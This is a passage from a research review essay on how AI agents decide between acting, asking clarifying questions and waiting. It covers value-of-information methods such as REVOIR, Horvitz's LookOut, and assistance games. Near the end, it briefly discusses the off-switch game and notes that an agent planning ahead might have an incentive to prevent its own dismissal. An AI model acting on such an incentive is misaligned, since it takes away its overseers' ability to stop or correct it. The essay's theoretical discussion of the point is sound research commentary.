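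| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the question costs, so on average it can't do worse than an agent that never asks. Gemini did worse in the last row, so it must have overestimated what it would learn, unless it was unlucky.

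The fourth step of the method could cause this kind of error. Ramsey's argument relied on the possible revised probabilities averaging out to the current one, but nothing ensures that a language model's new estimates will do so. Suppose the model assigns 60% to its best guess and considers a useless question. If its confidence tends to rise as a conversation gets longer, it might give 70% after either a yes or a no. The program would then calculate a ten-point gain from the question, although neither answer had any bearing on the guess.

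The size of the successes is also uncertain. At a cost of 0.05, the table shows a lead of 1.36, but the appendix gives scores of 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, tasks and cost, a lead of only 0.26. The appendix also shows three narrow losses for the method, which Dong and colleagues may have counted as matches. In one, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the method and 14.40 when it asked every question it was allowed.

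Dong and colleagues call the method "parameter-free" because nobody has to tune a threshold, but someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the reward for each outcome. Those numbers are easier to reuse than a threshold because the same penalty can be used for questions about both animals and diseases.

Two simplifications limit what we can learn from the experiments about ordinary conversations. Users can choose only from a fixed set of answers, so the program can't evaluate an open question like "What's the matter?", which many doctors would ask first. The program also assigns the same penalty to the 20th question as to the first, although a real user would probably mind the 20th more. The formula could include a rising penalty, as in DeepListener, if someone could work out how fast it should rise.

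### Who played Santa?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), an agent meant to handle open-ended language. They first tested it on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" The user could mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions.

REVOIR represents its beliefs as up to five weighted "particles", each a sentence describing what the user might mean. As the conversation continues, the model can keep, drop or replace particles. It also rates each one from 0 to 10 on how well it fits everything the user has written, and the program scales these ratings to add up to 1.

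The model evaluates acting by drafting an answer and scoring it against each particle, and the program takes the weighted average. The model evaluates asking by proposing five questions and simulating one reply to each question for every particle. After each simulated reply, it updates its beliefs, then drafts and scores a new answer. REVOIR subtracts a penalty for asking and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting.

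Suppose the 1947 film has a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3. Naming the right actor scores 1, naming the wrong one scores 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the agent answers without asking, its expected score is 0.7. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, it scores 1 less the 0.1 for asking, or 0.9, so it should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the full 1 as the question's value of information, whereas the usual definition counts only the gain from 0.7 to 1, which is 0.3.

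### Corrections instead of questions

Now suppose that the user can reply "I meant the remake" after a wrong answer, and that writing this correction also lowers the score by 0.1. If the agent answers at once, it scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.9 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.97. This is better than asking first, because the user makes the extra effort only when the guess is wrong.

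In general, if a correction always fixes the problem, acting first is better when

(1 − p) · (k + h) < c

where p is the probability that the first attempt is right, k is the cost of a correction, h is the harm that a wrong attempt does before the user corrects it, and c is the cost of asking. Naming the wrong actor does almost no harm. In the earlier example of the project folder, an agent that was 95% sure it could delete some files risked a loss of 100, so the left side is at least 5, and the agent should ask unless the question costs more than that.

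REVOIR accounts for a possible correction when it calculates the value of acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether this changed its behavior, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that maximizes expected information gain, and ReAct is a common prompting method that has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. Another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

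| | First answer is final: questions | Score | User can correct: questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 + 1.2 | 0.569 |
| REIGN | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 + 1.5 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |

When REVOIR could rely on corrections, it asked fewer than half as many questions, and the user had to step in fewer times in total. The totals for the other two methods rose. These REVOIR and REIGN figures come from runs with a generous budget of words that the user could read and write without penalty. With the smallest budget, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

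When the first answer was final, the calculation hardly helped this small model. With a tighter budget, REVOIR asked 4.0 questions and scored 0.544, practically the same as ReAct. REVOIR did better with larger models. With GPT-5.4-mini, it scored higher than ReAct at every level of reasoning effort, and maximizing information gain took more questions to reach a similar score.

### Answering every reading of the question

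Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did best by giving several possible answers instead of asking or guessing. In reply to the question about Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947, 1959, 1973 and 1994 versions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed it more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask. The scoring didn't penalize long answers, so these results exaggerate the benefit of listing several. But for a question like the one about Santa, reading an extra line about a remake is probably less trouble than answering a clarifying question.

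People do something similar. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. When participants didn't know what kind of drink the customer preferred, they tended to list everything if the menu was short and to ask about the preference if it was long. In a second experiment, with 118 people, participants were a little more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, than when it would be minor, such as opening the wrong cabinet.

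Tsvilodub and colleagues modeled the answers in the bar experiment with expected regret, which is the same as the value of perfect information. The calculation therefore seems to be a reasonable rough description of when people ask clarifying questions, as long as the options include answering more than one version of the question.

### Cooking for someone with hidden preferences

REVOIR's best results come from ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The table shows results for users whose preferences the agent had not seen.

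| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 37% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, beliefs about whole sets of preferences | 33–36% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, a separate belief about each preference | 50–51% | 2.0–2.2 |
| The same, with examples of other users' preferences | 56% | 1.9–2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

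For users whose preferences were among the examples, REVOIR satisfied up to 59%, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned model. In both cases, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model and needed no training.

However, much of the improvement came from how REVOIR represented its beliefs. Without examples, a version that used the same rule for asking but guessed at whole sets of preferences did no better than ReAct. Tracking each preference separately raised that version's results by about 15 percentage points. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test separate tracking with a simpler rule for asking in this task, so it is unclear how much the value-of-information calculation added.

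It is also unclear whether two questions were enough. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so 20 more would have been worthwhile if they had raised satisfaction by more than one percentage point. REVOIR stopped asking when satisfaction was still about ten points lower than with an agent that knew the preferences. The agent that always asked shows that more questions don't automatically help, but an agent with good estimates might have found a few more worth asking.

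### More reasoning, fewer questions

A simpler alternative is to let the model reason for longer and leave it to decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this with ReAct and GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they needed more information.

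This fits earlier evidence from *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), which gave reasoning models math problems with missing information. The models asked for it only about 25% of the time, and about 50% when told to ask. When they did ask, they were usually right about what was missing, so the main difficulty was deciding to ask.

Asking fewer questions would make sense if the extra reasoning had resolved the ambiguity. But a model can't determine which film this user saw last night by reasoning that the 1947 film is more famous. However, the finding comes from small, inexpensive models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

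### Can the model's estimates be trusted?

The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes mattered more. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that larger models produce better estimates, but that more reasoning effort does not consistently improve them.

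A model might also state one probability and act on another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that in medical diagnosis, stated probabilities often did not fully explain a model's decisions, although the gap was small for the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about the same cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single underlying degree of belief predicted most of the responses, and the stated probability was a fairly good measure of it. Weaker models were worse at following instructions about payoffs and thresholds.

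This is a good reason to leave the arithmetic to a separate program, especially with a weaker model. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, since a model can be consistent and wrong. The program also can't supply an intention the model never proposed. If none of REVOIR's five particles includes the remake, no question about the remake will look valuable.

An outside test shows that the estimates can go badly wrong. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted Dong and colleagues' method for eight models working in customer service and online shopping. In their version, a model asked a question if the answer was expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than about 0.27. Compared with letting the models ask freely, this didn't reduce the burden on simulated users, and task scores fell by two points out of 100.

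Zhang and colleagues then gave three GPT models a limit of one to three questions, with and without the calculation. The models asked equally often, but scored 4.5 points lower with the calculation. Another language model, whose ratings agreed well with human annotators' ratings, also judged their questions less useful with the calculation. Among the questions that the first version approved, the calculated value did not correlate with the judged usefulness.

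Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't test the original method in its original setting. Their version measured gains in probability and left out the stakes. But it got its interpretations, probabilities and imagined replies from language models in much the same way as the original, and those estimates were evidently poor guides to which questions were worth asking. Having the model check each question against a record of what the user had already written, without assigning the question a number, worked better. With the same limit on questions, this check reduced the burden on users by 13% and lowered task scores only slightly.

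### One question at a time

Both methods consider only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only together. They also compare asking now only with acting now, not with asking later. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that value-of-information methods predict that a question's timing should matter, but that none of those it reviews had measured whether it does. In the ADAPT kitchen, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't react to finding only two kinds of milk in the fridge.

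Even this limited calculation takes a lot of computation. With five particles and five candidate questions, REVOIR has to evaluate 25 imagined replies before it asks anything. On the ambiguous questions, it used four to eight times as many tokens as ReAct with the same small model. The extra computation is easy to justify if it prevents an agent from deleting the wrong files, but perhaps harder to justify if it only saves the user from reading one short question.

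### Simulated users and automatic scores

All these results come from simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user by having nine people read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would satisfy the user. These judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was stricter, and people agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore correct the agent less often, which would strengthen the case for answering first.

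The automatic scores were less reliable. When people preferred one of two answers, the scores matched their preference in 41 of 57 cases (72%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is enough to detect a large difference between methods, but many of the differences on the ambiguous questions were only one or two hundredths of a point.

When the simulated user brushed off 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", REVOIR still had the highest scores in the version where the first answer was final. Its internal model of the user didn't include this behavior, so the calculation can work even when that model has an error.

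### The old obstacles

Building a model for each program has become much easier. Lumière's experts covered about 40 problems in one spreadsheet program, whereas REVOIR can start from a single sentence about almost anything. Computation is also a smaller obstacle than it was for Boutilier, whose planner needed hours for four outcomes. This is partly because the new methods don't plan whole series of questions.

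Utilities have become only partly easier to get. A language model can judge whether an answer fits what someone meant, but neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether it can estimate how much a mistake would hurt a particular user. Both groups also chose the penalty for asking a question themselves, whereas Horvitz and Apacible tried to measure it from people.

Most of the remaining difficulties are now in the model's estimates, where they are harder to see. An expert could read Lumière's list of goals and notice a missing one, but REVOIR's list changes during the conversation. Developers can still record the program's estimate of how much each question would help and compare it with how much the answer did help. If the two are unrelated, a simple limit on the number of questions may work better.

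## What was rediscovered, and what is still forgotten?

Horvitz's comparison of acting, asking and doing nothing reappeared in the off-switch game and again in the language-model agents of 2026. The main papers that revived it don't cite him, and mostly didn't need to, because decision theory already supplied the arithmetic. But Horvitz also worked on problems that decision theory alone can't solve, such as how long to wait before interrupting someone and how to measure how much the interruption disrupts them. The two main agents that calculate the value of a question leave out both.

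### Who cites whom

The table shows which earlier work six of the later papers cite. The column for Horvitz covers anything he wrote, including the Lumière papers.

| Paper | Howard, or Raiffa and Schlaifer | Horvitz | Fern and colleagues | 2016 assistance-game paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assistance game (2016) | No | No | Yes | – |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game (2016) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
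| Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues (2026) | Both | No | No | No |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues (2026) | Both | No | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | No | No | No | No |

Only Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite both the decision theory of the 1960s and the assistance games of the 2010s. Li and colleagues instead trace their reward for information to a 1992 paper by David MacKay on choosing which data to collect. They also cite a 2018 paper by Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III that ranked clarifying questions by the expected value of perfect information, so language researchers were already using the idea eight years before the 2026 agents.

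A missing citation is weak evidence that someone didn't know about earlier work. Horvitz's 1999 paper cites neither Howard nor Raiffa and Schlaifer, only a review of decision theory in expert systems that he had co-written. Dong and colleagues don't cite work on assistance games, but one of them, Andreea Bobu, had co-written a 2025 paper with Hadfield-Menell that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as part of that work.

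Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also don't cite Dong and colleagues, who published a very similar method eight months earlier. If researchers can overlook work this recent and similar, it isn't surprising that both groups overlooked a paper from 1999.

### Russell and the value of computation

Stuart Russell co-wrote both 2016 papers and the AssistanceZero paper. Around 1990 he worked on the value of computation, which is how much a program's decision is expected to improve if it computes for longer, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The formula is the same as for the value of information, with the result of a calculation in place of the user's answer. Russell therefore didn't need Horvitz's paper to see that a robot might do better by waiting for a human's decision.

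The value of computation also matters for assistants that ask questions. Suppose asking lowers utility by 0.1, and the calendar assistant has a 30% chance of settling the matter by rereading the whole email thread. Rereading first therefore saves an expected 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the delay lowers utility by more than that, the assistant should ask at once. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the agent's own computation as a loss of utility in its decision, although their methods need far more computation than a simple prompt does.

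### Inheritance, a common source or reinvention?

Horvitz's influence is clearest in Electric Elves, the meeting agents of the early 2000s. Scerri and colleagues cited his work and set out to improve on it.

The off-switch game draws on the work of Fern and colleagues, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that their model uses the same kind of cooperative objective. Its resemblance to LookOut probably comes from a common source. The thresholds match because both models compare the same kinds of options by expected utility. The two 2016 papers start from old warnings about machines that people can't control, not from the problem of annoying software. One opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 remark that we had better be sure of the purpose we put into a machine, and the other with Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments.

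The framework of Dong and colleagues looks even more like Horvitz's. They say an agent should weigh the ambiguity of the request, the risk of the task and the cognitive load on the user. Horvitz's calculation has a counterpart for each, but so would any application of expected utility to the problem. Besides decision theory, Dong and colleagues draw on the rational speech act framework from linguistics and cognitive science, which treats talking as a choice with benefits and drawbacks. In 2015, Robert Hawkins and others used that framework to model how people weigh the information they expect from a question against the drawbacks of asking it.

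CIGAsk, the training method of Li and colleagues, gives separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. Paek and Horvitz's Quartet separated the same two choices in 2000. Independent reinvention is the best explanation for this similarity, because the two systems have little else in common and rewarding a model during training is quite different from calculating utilities during a conversation.

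### Where designers still learn about LookOut

Horvitz's paper is well known in interaction design. In *AI as Design Material*, a set of slides for a 2026 university course, Mutlu calls it "the foundational framework" for proactive intelligent systems and groups its twelve principles under four questions: whether acting is worthwhile, whether the system knows enough, whether the timing is right, and whether the user can stay in control. The system should act if every answer is yes, and otherwise ask or wait.

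This checklist is easier to use than the calculation, but it leaves out the trade-offs. A watch that detects a bad fall should call for help even if the timing is awkward. Mutlu also describes the watch's threshold for calling 911 as high, but by Horvitz's formula, high stakes should make the threshold low. If failing to call after a real fall is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the watch should call whenever the probability of a real fall is above 1%.

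Mutlu sees LookOut's pattern in Gmail's event detection, Apple's Siri Suggestions and Google Calendar. These products do resemble LookOut, but that doesn't show that their designers learned anything from it. Mutlu adds that every proactive system makes the expected-utility calculation implicitly. This is true only in the sense that any threshold implies some set of utilities, which a team that tunes autocorrect by trial and error may never have thought about.

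Amplify Partners' *The user modeling wars*, a blog post by an investment firm, remarks on "how unoriginal" current research on human-AI interaction seems and cites Horvitz's paper as a precedent. Robotics researchers also still use the term "mixed-initiative". *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person and a robot can each propose, accept or decline requests. The shared term alone doesn't prove that this work descends from Horvitz's, because James Allen and others were also writing about mixed-initiative interaction in 1999.

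So the work isn't forgotten. Designers still teach it, while the machine-learning papers in the table get the same mathematics from elsewhere.

### LookOut's features in 2025 and 2026

| Feature of LookOut | Status | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a good moment | Partly returned | In products that Mutlu describes, but not in the agents of Dong and colleagues or Nguyen-Hien and colleagues |
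| Cost depends on the user's attention | Absent from both of these agents | Dong and colleagues leave it to future research |
| Users can set the utilities | Partly returned | Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the cost of messages vary, but have not tried it with real users |
| Easy correction | Returned | Laidlaw and colleagues; Nguyen-Hien and colleagues |
| Easy dismissal | Partly returned | Dong and colleagues recommend it but leave it out of the calculation |
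| Less precise help when unsure | Returned | Laidlaw and colleagues |
| Learns by watching | Partly returned | Laidlaw and colleagues, within one session |

### Timing and attention

Horvitz describes two ways to use data on when people are ready for an offer. The designer can make the utilities change with time, so that timing becomes part of the calculation, or keep timing separate and delay each offer until the user is probably ready.

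The products Mutlu describes mostly work in the second way. The iPhone's Focus modes silence social apps during work, and Slack may show that it is 2:30 in the morning for a colleague and offer to send the message later. Both are useful, but neither compares the value of a particular message with the disruption it would cause.

Dong and colleagues give every question the same cost in their experiments. They call modeling people's cognitive load a major open problem and chose a simple cost to keep the trade-off clear. For questions about facts, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the cost on length. A message within a set number of words costs nothing, and the cost then rises linearly to 1 at twice that number. With a budget of 50 words for the user, a 60-word reply costs 0.2. Neither method accounts for whether the user is in the middle of something else.

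Timing mattered more in 1999 because LookOut approached people who hadn't asked for anything, whereas someone who has just typed a request to a chatbot is probably still looking at the screen. This difference is smaller when an agent works alone for an hour before asking a question.

The calendar example shows what such an agent could gain. Suppose p is 0.5, so a truthful answer is worth 0.4. The user is busy half the time, and a question lowers utility by 0.45 when the user is busy and by 0.1 otherwise.

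| Agent | Average gain over acting at once |
|---|---|
| Always asks immediately | 0.125 |
| Asks only if the user is free | 0.15 |
| Can also wait for the user to be free, losing 0.05 | 0.275 |

Knowing whether the user is busy helps only slightly if the agent has to choose between asking now and never asking. Most of the benefit comes from being able to postpone the question.

Dong and colleagues suggest improving their cost model through research with users. Microsoft researchers did some research of this kind in 2003 and 2004, using video labels and pop-ups. The Microsoft models described a few people at desktop computers and wouldn't transfer directly, but the methods might. Dong and colleagues point out that their decision rule works with any cost function, so a cost based on an estimate of the user's attention could replace the fixed one.

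Other recent work deals with parts of the problem. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when told that the user was a busy executive. Yu and colleagues want robots to adapt to partners whose willingness to help changes over time. Amplify Partners describe models from the company Thinking Machines that can interject while someone is still speaking, which requires timing the interjection to the second. These examples suggest that timing has not been forgotten, but none of them combines an estimate of the user's attention with the value of a particular question.

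### Settings that users can change

The cost function of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues is the closest successor to LookOut's adjustable utilities. In principle, users could set how heavily the function penalizes reading a question, writing an answer or receiving the wrong result.

To see how well their agent, REVOIR, would suit users with different preferences, the researchers subtracted a penalty from its score for each question or correction. With a small Llama model, REVOIR scored higher than the other methods at penalties above 0.008 when its first answer was final, and above 0.002 when users could correct it. Correctness ran from 0 to 1, so these ranges include anyone who would give up one percentage point or more of correctness to avoid a question. For each penalty, the researchers picked the word budget that had scored best, and they picked the other methods' settings the same way. That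 makes the comparison fair, but real users wouldn't know which budget matched their preferences.

Li and colleagues compare their results with those of a 2025 method by Jonathan Berant and others, which steers the model's behavior with a coefficient for the cost of asking. In their own method, the bonus and penalty for asking are fixed during training. They leave the choice of these values to the developer, advising anyone who deploys the method to adjust them for their own users.

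Users can also tell a language model "only ask me if you might break something", which they couldn't do with LookOut. Many people would probably find this easier than choosing utilities from 0 to 1, but nobody knows exactly what trade-off the model will infer from it.

### Corrections, refusals and silence

In its manual mode, LookOut could put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and the user could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. This was less intrusive than asking a question because the user didn't have to answer. As a modern equivalent, Mutlu cites the gray text that Gmail suggests as people write, which they can ignore by continuing to type. When an unwanted offer barely disturbs the user, the threshold for making it can be very low.

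User corrections have returned, and newer systems make more use of them. Horvitz let users edit LookOut's appointments, which reduced the harm from a wrong guess, but its decision rule didn't account for what the system could learn from an edit. REVOIR's decision rule does, and Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant also learns from corrections.

Dong and colleagues write that users should be able to decline a question or tell the agent to go ahead without an answer. However, their calculation includes only a fixed list of answers and leaves out the chance of getting none. Suppose users ignore one question in five, regardless of what they want. In the calendar example at p = 0.5, this lowers the value of asking from 0.4 to 0.32. If the interruption carries a penalty of 0.35, an agent that assumes it will always get an answer will ask when it shouldn't.

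Silence can also be informative. When nobody answered LookOut's question, it apologized and disappeared. The watch in Mutlu's example asks whether the wearer is OK and calls for help if it gets no reply within 60 seconds. Both defaults make sense, because people who ignore an offer to open their calendar probably don't want it, while people who don't respond after a fall may be unconscious.

### Doing less when unsure

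If LookOut couldn't find a specific time in an email, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their building game to allow this kind of partial help. An assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the planned house, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations. In one session, their assistant watched a person dig the outline of a foundation and then dug out the rest. It learned to help this way because such actions had a high expected reward, not because anyone had given it a rule about doing less when unsure.

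Dong and colleagues' agent can't do this in the guessing games, because it must end by choosing one animal or one disease from a list. A real medical assistant that can't decide between two diagnoses could recommend a test or a visit to a specialist.

### Learning by watching

LookOut kept learning from what its user did after reading each email, and the user could set a schedule for retraining. Recent agents learn from observation over shorter periods. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant infers the plan of a house from the blocks a person has placed, and Dong and colleagues' flight-booking agent is given five of the traveler's earlier choices. Neither paper tests whether an agent can learn over several months which questions a particular person finds worth answering.

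An agent can watch the user work only if the user does some of the work. LookOut ran on top of an ordinary calendar that people could edit themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, however, assume that users leave all physical actions to the agent. In their simulated kitchen, someone who wants non-dairy milk can say so but can't take it out of the fridge. Their agent therefore misses evidence that users could provide with no extra effort. The researchers plan to study tasks in which both the user and the agent act, which is what "mixed-initiative" originally meant.

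### How "defer" changed

A program can defer an action or defer *to* a person. Horvitz used "defer" in the first sense, and the off-switch paper uses it in the second.

Researchers were now studying a different problem, but the word hadn't changed. In the assistance-game paper from the same year, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it in Horvitz's sense when they defer a technical problem to future work. The off-switch game has only one round, and waiting for the human's response takes no time, so there is no better moment to wait for. LookOut had little need for a theory of handing over decisions, because the user had to save each appointment anyway.

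Electric Elves needed both meanings of "defer", and current agents do too. If an agent needs permission to delete files while its user is asleep, it should leave the decision to the user and wait until morning to ask. An instruction to "defer when unsure" leaves unclear which of these to do. An agent that only hands over the decision may wake the user, and one that only waits may delete the files in the morning without asking.

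### What the later work added

The most visible addition is open-ended language. LookOut could recognize dates, times and phrases such as "grab lunch", but it considered only one goal. The agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues can consider goals that no designer listed in advance. Their model of a conversation includes requests, questions, answers, corrections and messages that end the exchange.

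The off-switch game added the question of whether an agent would have an incentive to keep its off switch. Horvitz treated an easy way to dismiss the assistant as a feature the programmer could provide. LookOut had no reason to prevent dismissal because it made no plans that dismissal could disrupt, but an agent that plans ahead might have such a reason.

A related problem is that being stopped may distort what a learning agent learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in a 2016 paper, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, that some learning methods can still find the best policy for their original task if there are limits on how often people interrupt the agent.

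Assistance games also added a human who behaves strategically, whereas LookOut treated its user's behavior simply as evidence. If someone read an email and soon afterward opened the calendar for an unrelated reason, LookOut counted the email as relevant. A user who understood this could teach LookOut by opening the calendar soon after an email only when that email was relevant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the benefit of such teaching in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid while the robot tried to infer which areas were valuable. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. A human who only wanted to score well went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In the researchers' example, a human who was trying to teach visited both good areas. Over 500 sets of preferences, the robot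 did significantly better when the human had tried to teach. The lessons worked best when the robot expected the human to choose well but not perfectly.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still models the human as strategic. In its running example, a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and the robot has to infer which shape it is from where the person puts each block.

The recent agents have mostly dropped this feature. Laidlaw and colleagues train their assistant with a fixed model of how people build, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume a fixed policy for how users reply. Treating the user as fixed makes the problem much easier to solve. It also makes Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' user closer to the one in Fern and colleagues' model than to the one in the 2016 assistance game, although they cite the assistance game and not Fern and colleagues.

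Real users will probably adapt to their assistants. People who get tired of questions may start putting everything that matters into their first message. If one of them then asks for a pie without mentioning the filling, any filling will probably do. An agent that still expects short, careless requests would interrupt to ask which filling.
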